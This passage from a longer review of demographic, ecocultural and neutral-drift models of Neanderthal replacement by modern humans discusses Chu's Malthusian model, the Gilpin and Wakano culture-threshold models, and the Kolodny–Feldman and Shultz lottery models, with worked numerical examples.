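Bones provide good evidence of body size but not of energy use, so estimates of Neanderthal energy needs rely on equations derived from living people and on assumptions about activity, climate and clothing.

### Diet, division of labour, cooking and clothing

Besides raising the carrying capacity, a wider diet would have protected people when the main game was scarce. But bone chemistry mostly shows that Neanderthals and modern humans had similar diets. The share of heavy nitrogen in bone protein rises with each step up the food chain, and carbon helps distinguish food sources. In *Neanderthals versus Modern Humans*, Fabre, Condemi and colleagues (2011) used 599 measurements of humans and animals to estimate how much three broad food sources contributed to each group's diet. The proportions were similar for Neanderthals and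 the earliest modern humans in Europe, both across the whole dataset and in cold environments. The largest source supplied 48% to 67% of the Neanderthal diet and 58% to 72% of the modern human diet. The proportions differed in south-western Europe, but the modern human result there depended on a single individual. Modern humans of the later, colder period had a different pattern.

These percentages don't show what people actually ate, since the largest source has values typical of freshwater fish and few archaeologists would accept that Neanderthals lived mainly on fish. Fabre and colleagues intended them only for comparing the groups. The method also can't show whether two groups hunted the same herds, and it reveals little about plants, which contain less protein. The comparison does support strong competition for food, but it makes a wider diet a less likely source of any modern human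 advantage.

Tooth wear suggests that Neanderthals and modern humans coped differently with changes in climate. El Zaatari, Grine and colleagues (2016), in *Neandertal versus Modern Human Dietary Responses to Climatic Fluctuations*, examined microscopic scratches and pits on molars. They found that Neanderthal diets varied with the local vegetation, while modern human diets varied more with their tool tradition. Modern humans may therefore have kept a steadier food supply as the landscape changed, though tooth wear cannot show whether more of them survived as a result.

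The archaeologists Steven Kuhn and Mary Stiner argued in 2006 that modern humans also divided work by sex and age more fully than Neanderthals did. Among recent hunter-gatherers, women and children often collect plants and small animals or make clothing while men hunt large game. Kuhn and Stiner found few signs of these other activities at Neanderthal sites and inferred that women and children helped hunt large game. This would have exposed mothers and children to injury and left the group with little other food when a hunt failed. A fuller division of labor could plausibly have given modern humans both fewer deaths and a higher carrying capacity. However, the argument relies heavily on the absence of evidence, and plant foods and most clothing rarely survive.

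Cooking makes more of the energy in food available, so a population that cooked more could feed more people from the same carcasses. In a model by Anna Goldfield and colleagues (2018), greater use of fire gives modern humans an advantage over Neanderthals, who need more energy. The model shows that such a difference could matter, but evidence that Neanderthals used fire less has to come from elsewhere. Many Neanderthal sites have hearths, but in two caves in south-western France, traces of fire become rare in layers from cold periods. Neanderthals may have used less fire in those periods, or they may have stayed in the caves more briefly.

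Warmer clothing would have reduced deaths from cold, especially among babies, and lowered the amount of food people needed. Bones of hares, foxes and members of the weasel family are more common in early modern human layers than in Neanderthal ones. People may have used the animals' fur, and may also have eaten some of them. Eyed needles, the clearest evidence of fitted clothing, appear in western Europe more than 10,000 years after the last Neanderthals.

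Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, reviewed a wide range of claims that modern humans had superior weapons, hunting and other behaviour. They concluded that the archaeological differences were too small to explain the disappearance of Neanderthals. This conclusion is reasonable for a large advantage, but a 7% increase in the number of people the land could support might not be detectable in the tools.

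### Trade and fertility in economic models

Economists have asked which combinations of strengths and weaknesses would let modern humans outcompete Neanderthals. Horan, Bulte and Shogren (2005) modelled two populations that differ in how efficiently they turn effort into food. Without trade, the less efficient population dies out. If modern humans divide their labour and trade with each other, they can outcompete Neanderthals even if they are less efficient hunters.

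Suppose that half the adults in a band bring home three portions of meat for each day spent hunting and the other half bring home one. Everyone is equally good at making clothes and shelters, which takes up half of the band's working time. If all the adults split their time equally between the two jobs, the band averages one portion per adult per day. If the good hunters only hunt and the others only make things, the average rises to 1.5. Even if modern humans were 20% worse at hunting, they would still average 1.2 portions by specialising, which is more than the original one. But if good hunters brought home 2.2 portions and poor ones 1.8, specialising would raise the average only to 1.1, too little to make up for the same handicap.

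The result therefore depends on how unequal the hunters were and assumes that Neanderthals did not specialise in the same way, but archaeologists have not measured the inequality or Neanderthal specialisation.

Chu's 2022 model puts more weight on births. It is Malthusian, meaning that people have more children when they have more food, and food per head falls as the population grows. Each adult spends a fraction γ of their food, y, on raising children who cost ρ each, and so has γy/ρ children. Food depends on hunting skill θ, labour l and the land available per person. The number of children per adult is then:

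n = Ω × (land per person)^(1 − α), where Ω = γθl^α/ρ

Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how much food production depends on labour rather than land. If the two populations divide the land in proportion to their numbers, everyone has the same amount, and the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals is multiplied each generation by the ratio of their Ω values. Modern humans would need an Ω about 3.5% higher to replace Neanderthals in 5,000 years. This difference could come from hunting better, raising children with fewer resources, or having a stronger preference for children over their own consumption.

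The outcome depends just as much on how the populations divide the land. Chu's parameter φ measures how strongly a group's share of the land depends on its share of the people. At φ = 1, the two shares are equal and the population with the lower Ω disappears. Below 1, the smaller group holds more land per person, so both populations survive. With the same 3.5% advantage and α at 0.5, there would eventually be two modern humans for each Neanderthal at φ = 0.9 and nearly 1,000 for each at φ = 0.99. Exclusion therefore requires φ to be very close to 1, much as it requires almost complete niche overlap in the Lotka–Volterra model.

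Chu also notes that the result changes in the expected direction if each person needs a minimum amount of food before having any children. At φ = 1, a higher minimum makes a population more likely to die out. This puts the heavier Neanderthals at a disadvantage because they need more food than modern humans but get the same amount of land per person.

The evidence for a difference in fertility, the main difference in the model, is weaker than Chu suggests. Chu cites Trinkaus's 2011 paper as showing that Neanderthals had lower fertility, but Trinkaus only proposed higher modern human fertility as a possible explanation for a demographic advantage, if modern humans had one. Like Flores, Chu infers the advantage from the outcome, reasoning that modern humans must have had a higher Ω because they survived, and that if Neanderthals were the stronger hunters, the difference must lie in γ or ρ.

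*A Malthusian Model of Hybridization in Human Evolution* (Chu 2025), a later version, adds interbreeding. In every generation, a fraction σ of each population leaves to form a mixed group, which multiplies that population's growth by 1 − σ. If 5% of Neanderthals and 1% of modern humans left, modern humans would gain about 4% on Neanderthals in each generation even if both had the same number of children. A smaller population could easily lose a larger share, since each mixed couple takes one person from each side. Some of what looks like low Neanderthal fertility in these models could therefore be absorption into the mixed group.

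Researchers can directly observe the heavier Neanderthal body and the later peak in childhood stress, but neither has a proven effect on population growth. The overlap in diet is also well supported, but it only makes competition likely and does not favour either side. There is some indirect evidence that modern humans had a fuller division of labour, cooked more and had better clothing. Claims that they were more fertile, spaced births more closely or were the only ones to trade regularly still rest mainly on the Neanderthals' disappearance.

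## Models in which culture raises the number of people the land can support

Culture can raise a population's carrying capacity without any advantage in bodies or brains. Better traps or warmer shelters let the same valley support more people, and a larger population may in turn find it easier to invent and remember such techniques. William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki modelled this feedback in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (2016). Their carrying capacity changes with what people know, whereas in the models described so far the modeller chooses its value.

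### Culture in the competition equations

Gilpin and colleagues started from the Lotka–Volterra competition model and gave each population a culture level, z. With modern humans as population 1 and Neanderthals as population 2, the equations for modern humans are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁[1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/M₁(z₁)]

dz₁/dt = −γ₁z₁ + δ₁N₁

Those for Neanderthals have the same form with the subscripts swapped. N, r and a keep their earlier meanings, and the other symbols are new:

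- z is the culture level. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, suggest thinking of it as the number of cultural traits or the size or sophistication of the toolkit.
- M(z) is the carrying capacity, which rises with the culture level.
- γ is the rate at which culture fades when nobody renews it, because people forget techniques or die without passing them on.
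- δ is the amount of culture that each person adds per year, so a larger population innovates more.

The culture level z stops changing when losses equal gains, at z = (δ/γ)N, so a population of constant size ends up with a culture level proportional to its size. But reaching that level takes time, and in the meantime a small population can have far more culture than it could maintain.

### Two stable states and a threshold

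A population on its own is in balance when its numbers equal the carrying capacity that its own culture provides:

N = M(δN/γ)

If M rises gently, only one population size satisfies this equation. There can be two stable sizes only if M rises steeply somewhere, so that a 1% increase in culture raises the carrying capacity by more than 1%. Over that range, population growth produces enough extra culture to raise the carrying capacity by more than the population grew, so the population keeps growing until M levels off. In the same way, a decline over that range leads to further decline.

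The simplest example is a step-shaped M. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the land supports 1,000 people when the culture level is below 1,500 and 2,500 people otherwise, and that δ equals γ, so culture settles at a level equal to the number of people. A population of 1,000 maintains a culture level of 1,000, which is too low to raise the carrying capacity, so the population stays at 1,000. A population of 2,500 maintains a level of 2,500, which is high enough for the land to keep supporting 2,500 people. Two groups of equally clever people could therefore remain at these different sizes indefinitely.

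The feedback between population and technology need not produce a threshold. In *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (2009), Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that this feedback would put freely growing societies on a stable path of growth. The threshold comes from the steep part of M, the curve relating carrying capacity to culture, and nobody has measured that curve for any Ice Age population.

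### How a small group can displace a large one

Suppose that 100 modern humans from a population in the high state move into a region with 1,000 Neanderthals in the low state. The two populations use the same resources, and each can grow by up to 2% a year. The modern humans have a culture level of 2,500, so the land can support 2,500 of them, but it already holds as many Neanderthals as it can support. As the modern humans multiply, the Neanderthals decline.

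However, 100 people cannot maintain that much culture, and it starts to fade as soon as they arrive. They succeed only if their numbers pass 1,500 before their culture level falls below 1,500. Solving the equations step by step gives these results:

| Rate at which culture fades | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | Modern humans pass 1,500 after about 275 years, and Neanderthals are down to their last member after about 500 |
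| 2% a year | Culture falls below the threshold after 27 years, when there are fewer than 140 modern humans |

In the second case, both populations have the same carrying capacity from then on, and modern humans remain a minority of about one in eight with no advantage left. A fading rate of about 0.29% a year, or one-seventh of the maximum growth rate, separates the two cases. Only the ratio of the two rates matters. A population that breeds quickly can reach the size its inherited culture supports before that culture fades, which is why Gilpin and colleagues found that a small group was more likely to exclude a larger one when numbers changed faster than culture.

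A group of 10 newcomers, instead of 100, could withstand a cultural loss of no more than about 0.14% a year. This makes first arrivals vulnerable, although real migrants may have slowed the loss by keeping in touch with the people they left.

In another version of the model, the competition coefficients also depend on the difference in culture level, so the more advanced population does more harm to its rival than it suffers. This again makes exclusion more likely. The advantage could represent better weapons as well as better hunting. In Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers*, Feldman said that there was presumably a lot of violence at the time and that people could use a hand axe constructively or destructively.

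The model shows that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without being more intelligent or more numerous where the two populations met, but it does not explain why modern humans had the higher level of culture. If both populations had the same abilities, Neanderthals could equally well have been in the high state.

### Two waves of advance

Wakano and colleagues, who included all three authors of the 2016 model, extended it across space. They replaced the culture level with Z, the density of people who have some useful skill. For modern humans, the equations are:

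∂N₁/∂t = D ∂²N₁/∂x² + rN₁[1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/M(Z₁)]

∂Z₁/∂t = D ∂²Z₁/∂x² + rZ₁[1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/M(Z₁)] − γZ₁ + δ(N₁ − Z₁)

The terms with D describe people moving at random along a line, x. Each newborn picks a random member of its own population to learn from and acquires the skill if that person has it. Skilled people lose the skill at rate γ, and unskilled people discover it at rate δ. The share of skilled people therefore settles at θ = δ/(γ + δ), however large the population is. The carrying capacity jumps from a low value, M_L, to a high one, M_H, when the density of skilled people reaches a critical value, Z*, which corresponds to a total population density of Z*/θ.

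The equations and parameters are the same for Neanderthals as for modern humans. Only the starting conditions differ. Modern humans begin at the high carrying capacity in one half of the line, which represents Africa, and Neanderthals begin at the low carrying capacity in the other half, which represents Eurasia. Wakano and colleagues attributed this difference to historical accident and conceded that it "may be special pleading".

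In one of the main examples, M_L is 20, M_H is 50 and the competition coefficient is 0.5. With these values, modern humans spread into Neanderthal territory in two waves.

| Stage at a given place | Modern human density | Neanderthal density |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 0 | 20 |
| After the first wave | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| After the second wave | 50 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary because only the ratios affect the outcome. In the first wave, modern humans can enter because Neanderthals leave part of the niche unused, not because of culture, and they advance at a speed of 2√(Dr(1 − a)). They are too sparse at the front to have enough skilled people, so their carrying capacity drops to the low value and the two populations coexist. The second wave starts from the crowded region behind the front. Migrants from there raise the local density above the threshold, the carrying capacity jumps,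 and the growing modern human population displaces the Neanderthals.

Complete replacement requires a competition coefficient above M_L/M_H, which is 0.4 here. This is the Lotka–Volterra condition again, with culture providing the difference in carrying capacity. Because that difference is so large, replacement can be complete even if the two niches are not nearly identical. If they are nearly identical, with coefficients above about 0.95, the first wave slows so much that the two waves merge.

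With less competition, Neanderthals survive at low density among the modern humans. At a competition coefficient of 0.1, the densities are about 15 for Neanderthals and 48 for modern humans. Wakano and colleagues call this assimilation because they assume interbreeding would absorb the smaller population, though the model does not include interbreeding. In this case, the model also produces a third wave, in which a few Neanderthals spread into Africa. The researchers acknowledge that genetic studies do not support this.

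A head start does not guarantee success either. According to the approximate formula, the second wave in the replacement example moves forward only if the threshold density is below about 30. If the threshold is higher, the wave moves backwards, modern humans lose the high state even in Africa, and both populations end up at the same low density everywhere.

Modern humans can also win from a weaker starting position. If only some of them begin in the high state and the threshold is low enough, that state first spreads through the rest of their range. They can even start at the same low density as the Neanderthals if enough of them have the skill. When r is greater than γ + δ, any density of skilled people above Z* is enough.

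### Speeds and overlap in real units

*The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano, 2026) converts these speeds into kilometres a year. If a population could grow by 4.6% a year, doubling every 15 years, and D was 10 km² a year and the threshold density 26, the first wave would travel at 0.96 km a year and the second at about 0.20 km. With a maximum growth rate of 2% a year, the speeds would be about 0.63 and 0.13 km a year.

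Because the second wave is slower, the two populations overlap for longer the further they are from the place of first contact. The overlap at a distance L is:

L × (1/v₂ − 1/v₁)

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the first and second waves. On the values that Kumata and colleagues used, this comes to about 3,900 years for every 1,000 km. Western Europe is some 3,000 km from the eastern Mediterranean, so Neanderthals and modern humans would have shared it for more than 11,000 years. That is much too long. Kumata and colleagues offer the values only as an illustration, and a lower threshold would speed up the second wave. But the calculation does show that the model fits the dates only if the skill was fairly easy to sustain or the niches overlapped heavily.

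The predicted pattern is also hard to find in Europe. In the regional dates that Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues compiled, the two populations overlapped for thousands of years around the lower Danube, a likely entry route, but not at all in Britain, at the far end. The model assumes the same environment everywhere, which may explain the mismatch. Alternatively, the first wave may have left too few traces to find, as Wakano and colleagues suggest for regions where the expected early sites are missing. They may be right, but this explanation makes the prediction difficult to test.

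### Matching the waves to stone tools

Several archaeologists had already proposed that modern humans entered Europe in two main waves. Wakano and colleagues connect the first with the Initial Upper Palaeolithic, a group of traditions found from central Europe to Mongolia. Its tools include robust blades made partly by older methods, and only a few of its sites in Europe and the eastern Mediterranean have bone tools or ornaments. They connect the second wave with the Protoaurignacian (the earliest Aurignacian in Europe) and the similar Early Ahmarian of the eastern Mediterranean. These two traditions have many more bladelets and more sites than the Initial Upper Palaeolithic, which may indicate a larger population.

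The proposed skill is making and using bladelets, which may have saved stone and served as parts of spears and other composite tools. The evidence for this is mixed. Nobody has shown that the bladelets of the eastern Mediterranean came from Africa, so modern humans probably left Africa without them. Neanderthals also made some bladelets at several French sites. The model suggests that the Initial Upper Palaeolithic should appear before the bladelet traditions, but it does not do so in western Europe, the Zagros or the Caucasus.

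Kumata and colleagues studied what happens when the two waves pass through a narrow corridor into open country. The first wave always gets through, but the second may stop at the exit, because people spread out sideways as they leave the corridor and their density falls below the threshold. With the values above, a corridor narrower than about 29 km stops the second wave. If the threshold density is 28 instead of 26, this critical width rises to about 80 km.

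They suggest that this may be why Ahmarian bladelets reached the Sinai Peninsula but not north-eastern Africa, and why the Aurignacian is so sparse in much of Iberia. The Isthmus of Suez is about 125 km wide, so the wave would stop there only if the model had a higher threshold, slower population growth or a narrower habitable strip. In this account the skill also spreads towards Africa, whereas in the main 2018 simulation it spread out of Africa. Both could be true if the high state began among modern humans in the eastern Mediterranean, but then Africa was not the source of their cultural advantage.

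### Whether larger populations have more complex cultures

All these models assume that more people can sustain more culture. A few months after Gilpin and colleagues published their model, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they argued that no archaeological data support the inference that modern behaviour emerged during population growth. They also found that the Tasmanian record contradicts the theory.

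Tasmania matters because the anthropologist Joseph Henrich had used it in 2004 to argue that a shrinking pool of teachers can cause a society to lose skills. In his model, learners try to copy the most skilled person but usually do worse. Occasionally someone does better, and this is more likely to happen when there are more learners. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, restate the model in their reply to Vaesen and colleagues. The average skill changes in each generation by:

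p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Here α is the average loss in copying, β measures how much the results vary, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. A share p of learning comes from the most skilled person, and the rest comes from parents. Skill improves only if ln N is greater than α/β − 0.577. For a skill with α/β of 6, about 230 people are enough, but a skill with α/β of 8 requires about 1,700.

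Vaesen and colleagues objected that the effect disappears if people learn only from their parents, from random others or from the majority. Henrich and colleagues replied that this is the special case in which nobody copies the most skilled person (p = 0). They argued that any higher value of p changes how fast skill rises or falls, but not the number of people needed to maintain it. They also cited evidence that the Aka, foragers in Central Africa, learn first from their parents and later from great hunters. On this point the reply is convincing, since it would be surprising if nobody ever tried to copy the best hunter.

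The evidence from recent hunter-gatherers is more of a problem. Mark Collard, one of the critics, and his co-workers compared the toolkits of these groups and found no significant relationship between population size and the complexity of the tools. Henrich and colleagues answered that the number of people who share information matters, not the census population, and that small groups in regular contact can have a rich culture. They also point to laboratory experiments in which larger or better-connected groups accumulated more skill. Aoki argued that a comparison of toolkits may miss the effect if all the groups are near the same one of the two stable states.

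Both defences are reasonable, but each has a drawback. If contact between groups matters more than numbers, even an accurate count of Neanderthals and modern humans would not show which had the cultural advantage. And if all recent hunter-gatherers are in the same state, they provide no evidence that the other state exists.

The dispute affects the two Neanderthal models differently. Gilpin and colleagues assume directly that culture grows with population size. In the model by Wakano and colleagues, people learn from random members of their own population, a form of learning that Vaesen and colleagues said produces no effect of population size. The share of skilled people in the model is therefore the same in a small population as in a large one. The feedback comes entirely from the assumption that the carrying capacity jumps when skilled people reach a certain density. This avoids the argument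 over copying the most skilled people, but archaeologists have not measured such a jump.

These models also leave out overhunting. If better techniques let people kill game faster than it could breed, more culture might eventually lower the number of people the land could support. *Climate, culture and population size* describes a model in which culture raises the carrying capacity, but people can also deplete their resources while the climate changes.

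### Why Neanderthals did not simply copy

In both models, people learn only from their own kind. This restriction matters a great deal because the populations are otherwise identical in the main 2018 simulations. If Neanderthals had also acquired the skill and reached the high state, each population would have settled at a density of 33 in the example above, and neither would have displaced the other.

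The two-wave model contains a partial answer. The modern humans of the first wave are few, and with θ at one half, only half of them have the skill, so Neanderthals would have had few people to learn from before the second wave arrived. The skill would also have been of limited use to Neanderthals at first. Their density after the first wave is 13.3, and the critical density of skilled people is 13, so practically every Neanderthal would have had to master the skill before the land could support more of them.

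Learning a technique also takes closer contact than seeing its products. A Neanderthal who found a bone point could have imitated its shape without knowing how modern humans had made it. Francesco d'Errico and colleagues argued in 1998 that neither Châtelperronian nor Aurignacian people had learned from the other, because they made bone tools and ornaments in different ways. Tostevin (2007), in *Social Intimacy, Artefact Visibility and Acculturation Models of Neanderthal–Modern Human Interaction*, agreed that these differences are evidence against techniques having spread, but argued that many historical examples of contact between cultures complicate arguments based on dates and layers.

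The Châtelperronian is a natural place to look for copying because it is the first clear appearance of Upper Palaeolithic technology in France and northern Spain (*Stone tools in shifting sands*). *Epistemological reflections on the concept of ‘technological transfer’ in prehistory* sets out what archaeologists would have to establish: that there were two distinct groups, that they did not invent the technique independently, and that the similarity results from organised exchange between them. The first condition has not been established for the Châtelperronian, since it is uncertain whether Neanderthals made it.

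Neanderthals might have been replaced even if they had copied modern humans' techniques. Wakano and colleagues describe an earlier model by Aoki (1998) in which Neanderthals learned techniques from modern humans. It predicted that transitional traditions such as the Châtelperronian would replace the Mousterian, and that the Upper Palaeolithic would then replace them. But modern humans could have prevailed after sharing their techniques only if they had some other advantage that Neanderthals could not learn.

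## Models without any advantage: chance and one-way migration

Modern humans may have had no advantage. When two equally capable populations compete for a limited number of places, chance alone eventually eliminates one of them, and a small amount of migration from outside can determine which one. Kolodny and Feldman (2017) modelled this process in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, and in their model the Neanderthals disappear even though neither population has an advantage. Kolodny had first wanted to calculate the size of the modern human advantage, but Bangor Daily News' *Humans didn't outsmart the Neanderthals. We just outlasted them* (2017) reports that he needed a baseline to compare it with: "What do I expect would have happened by default?"

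### A lottery among bands

The model has two regions. Africa holds N₂ bands, all modern human at the start. Europe, which here includes the eastern Mediterranean, holds N₁ bands, all Neanderthal. Each step in Europe goes as follows:

- With probability M₂, a copy of an African band arrives.
- One European band, picked at random, dies out.
- A copy of one of the surviving European bands, or the new arrival if there is one, takes over the empty territory. Every candidate has the same chance.

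A band may die out in a bad winter or lose its land in a fight. The model covers both cases, as long as Neanderthal and modern human bands are equally likely to suffer them.

Suppose that modern humans hold i of the N₁ territories and nobody arrives. They gain a territory if a Neanderthal band dies and a modern human band replaces it, and lose one in the opposite case:

P(gain) = (N₁ − i)/N₁ × i/(N₁ − 1)

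P(loss) = i/N₁ × (N₁ − i)/(N₁ − 1)

At each step, modern humans are as likely to gain a band as to lose one. With 30 modern human bands out of 100, the chance of each is about 21%, and in the remaining steps a band replaces another of its own kind. The number of modern human bands rises and falls at random until it reaches zero or 100. Since gains and losses balance, the average over many runs stays at 30, which is possible only if 30% of the runs end at 100 and the rest at zero. A population's chance of fixation, or ending up with every territory, is thus its share of the bands at the start. A single band among 100 has a 1% chance.

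### Why one-way migration makes the outcome certain

Arrivals from Africa hardly change these odds. With 30 modern human bands out of 100 and an arrival every ten steps, the chance of a gain exceeds that of a loss by only 0.07 percentage points. But if modern humans die out in Europe, another band eventually arrives, whereas Neanderthals have no outside population to replace them. Modern humans are therefore certain to take over eventually, however rare the migrants are and however many Neanderthals there were. In Cosmos' *Neanderthal extinction a fizzle, not a bloodbath*, Kolodny described "a very slow trickle of very small groups", hundreds of years apart, rather than a wave sweeping across the continent.

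Replacement is eventually certain, but it can take a long time. With 100 territories and one band arriving every ten steps, each new band has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the empty territory, so one settles about every 1,000 steps. Its descendants then have about a 1 in 100 chance of taking over Europe, so the successful band settles after about 100,000 steps on average. In general, the wait is about N₁²/M₂ steps, where N₁ is the number of bands in Europe and M₂ is the number of arrivals per step, so doubling the number of bands makes the wait four times as long. The takeover that follows also takes time proportional to N₁². Kolodny and Feldman ran 500 simulations for each population size and found the same relationship.

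If migration is rare or Europe holds few bands, all the modern humans there may descend from a single migrant band. Evidence of only one successful migration out of Africa is therefore compatible with repeated arrivals.

### Migration in both directions

If Neanderthals can also settle in Africa, either population can win, and numbers become important. When a band is equally likely to send out migrants wherever it lives, the chances are roughly:

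P(modern humans win)/P(Neanderthals win) ≈ (N₂/N₁)²

The population with more bands is more likely to replace the other, because it sends out more migrants and those migrants have fewer territories to take over. If Africa has twice as many bands as Europe, modern humans replace Neanderthals about 80% of the time, and with ten times as many they do so about 99% of the time.

Kolodny and Feldman also simulated 500 modern human bands in Africa and 50 Neanderthal bands in Europe, and made each Neanderthal band ten times as likely as a modern human band to send out migrants. Equal numbers of migrants then travelled in each direction, but Neanderthals outlasted modern humans in only about 10% of the runs. They had an even chance only when each of their bands was 100 times as likely to send out migrants.

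The genetic evidence suggests that the effective population size of modern humans, most of whom lived in Africa, was 3.5 to 7 times that of Neanderthals. If the numbers of bands were in the same ratio, the formula would give modern humans a 92% to 98% chance of replacing Neanderthals. With equal numbers, the chance would be 50%. The claim that population size makes no difference therefore holds only if migration was strictly one-way.

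### Whether the replacement was too fast for chance

To compare the model with the archaeological record, Kolodny and Feldman measured how long the two populations coexisted in each run, from when modern humans last held 10% of the territories to when they last reached 90%. They measured time by how many times an average territory changed hands, including changes between two bands of the same species. They would reject the model if the real coexistence was as short as in the fastest 5% of runs.

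Kolodny and Feldman took the real coexistence to be 12,000 years. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, Europe has 100 bands, and the test rejects the model only if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. That rate gives 24 changes in 12,000 years, so in the fastest 5% of runs each territory changes hands up to about 24 times. For comparison, they cite a review of recent traditional societies in which 2% to 30% of groups lost their place in each generation, or one change every 80 to 1,250 years. Those societies were mostly settled farmers in much larger groups, so they are a rough guide at best.

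The test is lenient because the model passes even if only its unusually fast runs match the record. The number of changes per territory averages about 0.7 times the number of bands, or 70 for 100 bands. An average run with 100 bands would fit into 12,000 years only if each territory changed hands every 170 years.

The period of 12,000 years is also generous, because it covers the whole of Europe and the eastern Mediterranean, and the two populations need not have been in the same region. In the model all the bands compete with one another, so the overlap within a region is the better comparison. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues estimate this overlap at nearly 5,000 years on the lower Danube and zero in several other regions. With an overlap of 5,000 years, the test would reject the model if territories changed hands less than about once in 200 years. For an average run to fit within that time,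 they would have to change hands every 70 years. A change every 200 years is plausible, but one every 70 years is faster than any rate in the review.

The number of bands matters as much as the dates. A population of 70,000 in bands of 50 would form 1,400 bands, far more than the 500 in the largest simulations. If the same proportions hold, territories would have to change hands at least every 36 years. Kolodny and Feldman avoid this by pairing larger populations with larger groups, such as 50,000 people in groups of 500, again 100 groups. But then a whole group of 500 has to die out or lose its land at once, which must happen less often than losing a single band.

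Chance works this quickly only because the members of a band share the same fate. An earlier model, in *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans* (Neves and Serva, 2012), applies chance to individuals. Each member of a new generation belongs to one of the two populations with a probability equal to that population's current share of the total. In the runs that matched the Neanderthal DNA of living people, Neanderthals died out after an average of 0.58N generations, where N is the combined number of people. With 20-year generations and 10,000 people, that is 116,000 years, which fit the 130,000-year coexistence in the Middle East that Neves and Serva were trying to explain. The average would fall to 5,000 years only if N were about 430. Larger populations change even more slowly. *Population genetics* (2024) calculates that a million people would need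 28 million years to lose half their genetic diversity by chance.

Kolodny and Feldman's test also leaves out the time taken by failed attempts. If each of 100 territories changes hands every 170 years, a band dies out somewhere in Europe every 1.7 years, and with an arrival every ten steps, a migrant band arrives every 17 years. One settles every 1,700 years, but the one whose descendants take over settles after an average of 170,000 years. Kolodny and Feldman point out that modern humans reached the eastern Mediterranean as early as 120,000 years ago and interbred with Neanderthals long before the final replacement. More migration would shorten the wait, but even at the high rate of one band every 1.7 years, the whole process would average about 28,000 years.

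The course of the replacement could provide better evidence than its length. A steady rise in modern human numbers need not result from an advantage, because many of the runs decided by chance also rise steadily near the end. Before that final rise, however, modern humans without an advantage sometimes reach a substantial share of the population and then fall back. A strong advantage makes such a reversal very unlikely, so evidence of a reversal would count against a strong advantage. Archaeologists might not recognise one, though, because early modern humans made tools that are easy to mistake for Neanderthal ones.

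### Weighing numbers against fitness

Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), of McGill University, wrote the main reply to Kolodny and Feldman, *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*. Their model places the bands in a single line, with Neanderthals on the left and modern humans on the right. In each cycle, every band has a 1% chance of dying, and a copy of a neighbouring band takes its place. The neighbours belong to different populations only at the border, where modern humans take the empty territory with probability w, which the paper calls their fitness. When w is 0.5, neither population has an advantage.

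Since only the border matters, the contest is again a random walk. If modern humans start with m of the L bands, their chance of taking over the whole line is:

P = (1 − ρᵐ)/(1 − ρᴸ), where ρ = (1 − w)/w

When w is 0.5, the formula does not apply and the chance is m/L, as before. The table gives the results for a line of 100 bands.

| Modern human bands at the start | w = 0.45 | w = 0.49 | w = 0.50 | w = 0.51 | w = 0.55 |
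|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.9% | 10% | 34% | 87% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 12% | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 90 | 13% | 66% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If modern humans start with 10 of the 100 bands and have no advantage, they replace Neanderthals 10% of the time. To raise that to 34%, they would need either 34 bands or a fitness of 0.51, which means winning 51 of every 100 contests at the border. A fitness of 0.55 has the same effect as adding 77 bands to the original 10. Numbers can still outweigh a small disadvantage, since modern humans who start with 90 bands and a fitness of 0.49 replace Neanderthals about two-thirds of the time.

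An advantage also makes the number of newcomers matter more than their share of the total. Ten bands in a line of 1,000 win 1% of the time by chance alone, but 33% of the time at a fitness of 0.51. As a rough rule, an advantage of δ = w − 0.5 outweighs chance once the fitter side has more than 1/(4δ) bands, which is 25 bands at 0.51 and five at 0.55. A small founding group could easily die out despite its advantage, while a population of a few hundred bands with the same advantage would almost never do so.

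These advantages are larger than they look on this scale. At 0.55, modern humans win 55 contests for every 45 they lose, which is 22% more wins than losses. At 0.51, they win 4% more than they lose. These figures apply only to contests at the border, so they cannot be compared directly with the growth advantage of 3.5% per generation calculated earlier.

Shultz and colleagues also cite a genetic simulation by Harris and Nielsen in which Neanderthals had accumulated so many harmful mutations that they were only 63% as fit as modern humans, or 39% under another assumption. They convert these figures to 0.61 and 0.72 for w. If Neanderthals had only 63% as many surviving children as modern humans, the ratio of the two populations would change a thousandfold in about 15 generations, far too fast for an overlap of thousands of years. Neanderthals had also survived for hundreds of thousands of years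 with most of these mutations, so the figures probably overstate the handicap in everyday life.

### How long chance takes on a line

The stronger part of the McGill argument concerns time. Without an advantage, the border makes an average of m(L − m) moves before one side is gone. With 50 bands on each side (m = 50, L = 100), that is 2,500 moves, or about 250,000 cycles, because the border moves about once every 100 cycles. At a fitness of 0.55, the same outcome takes only 50,000 cycles.

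A band in the model lasts 100 cycles on average. Shultz and colleagues calculated how long a band would last if the replacement took 10,000 years. The table extends their calculation to other values and to a replacement that took 5,000 years.

| Fitness of modern humans | Cycles until one side is gone | Life of a band if that took 10,000 years | Life of a band if that took 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
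| 0.50 | 250,000 | 4 years | 2 years |
| 0.51 | 190,000 | 5 years | 3 years |
| 0.55 | 50,000 | 20 years | 10 years |
| 0.60 | 25,000 | 40 years | 20 years |

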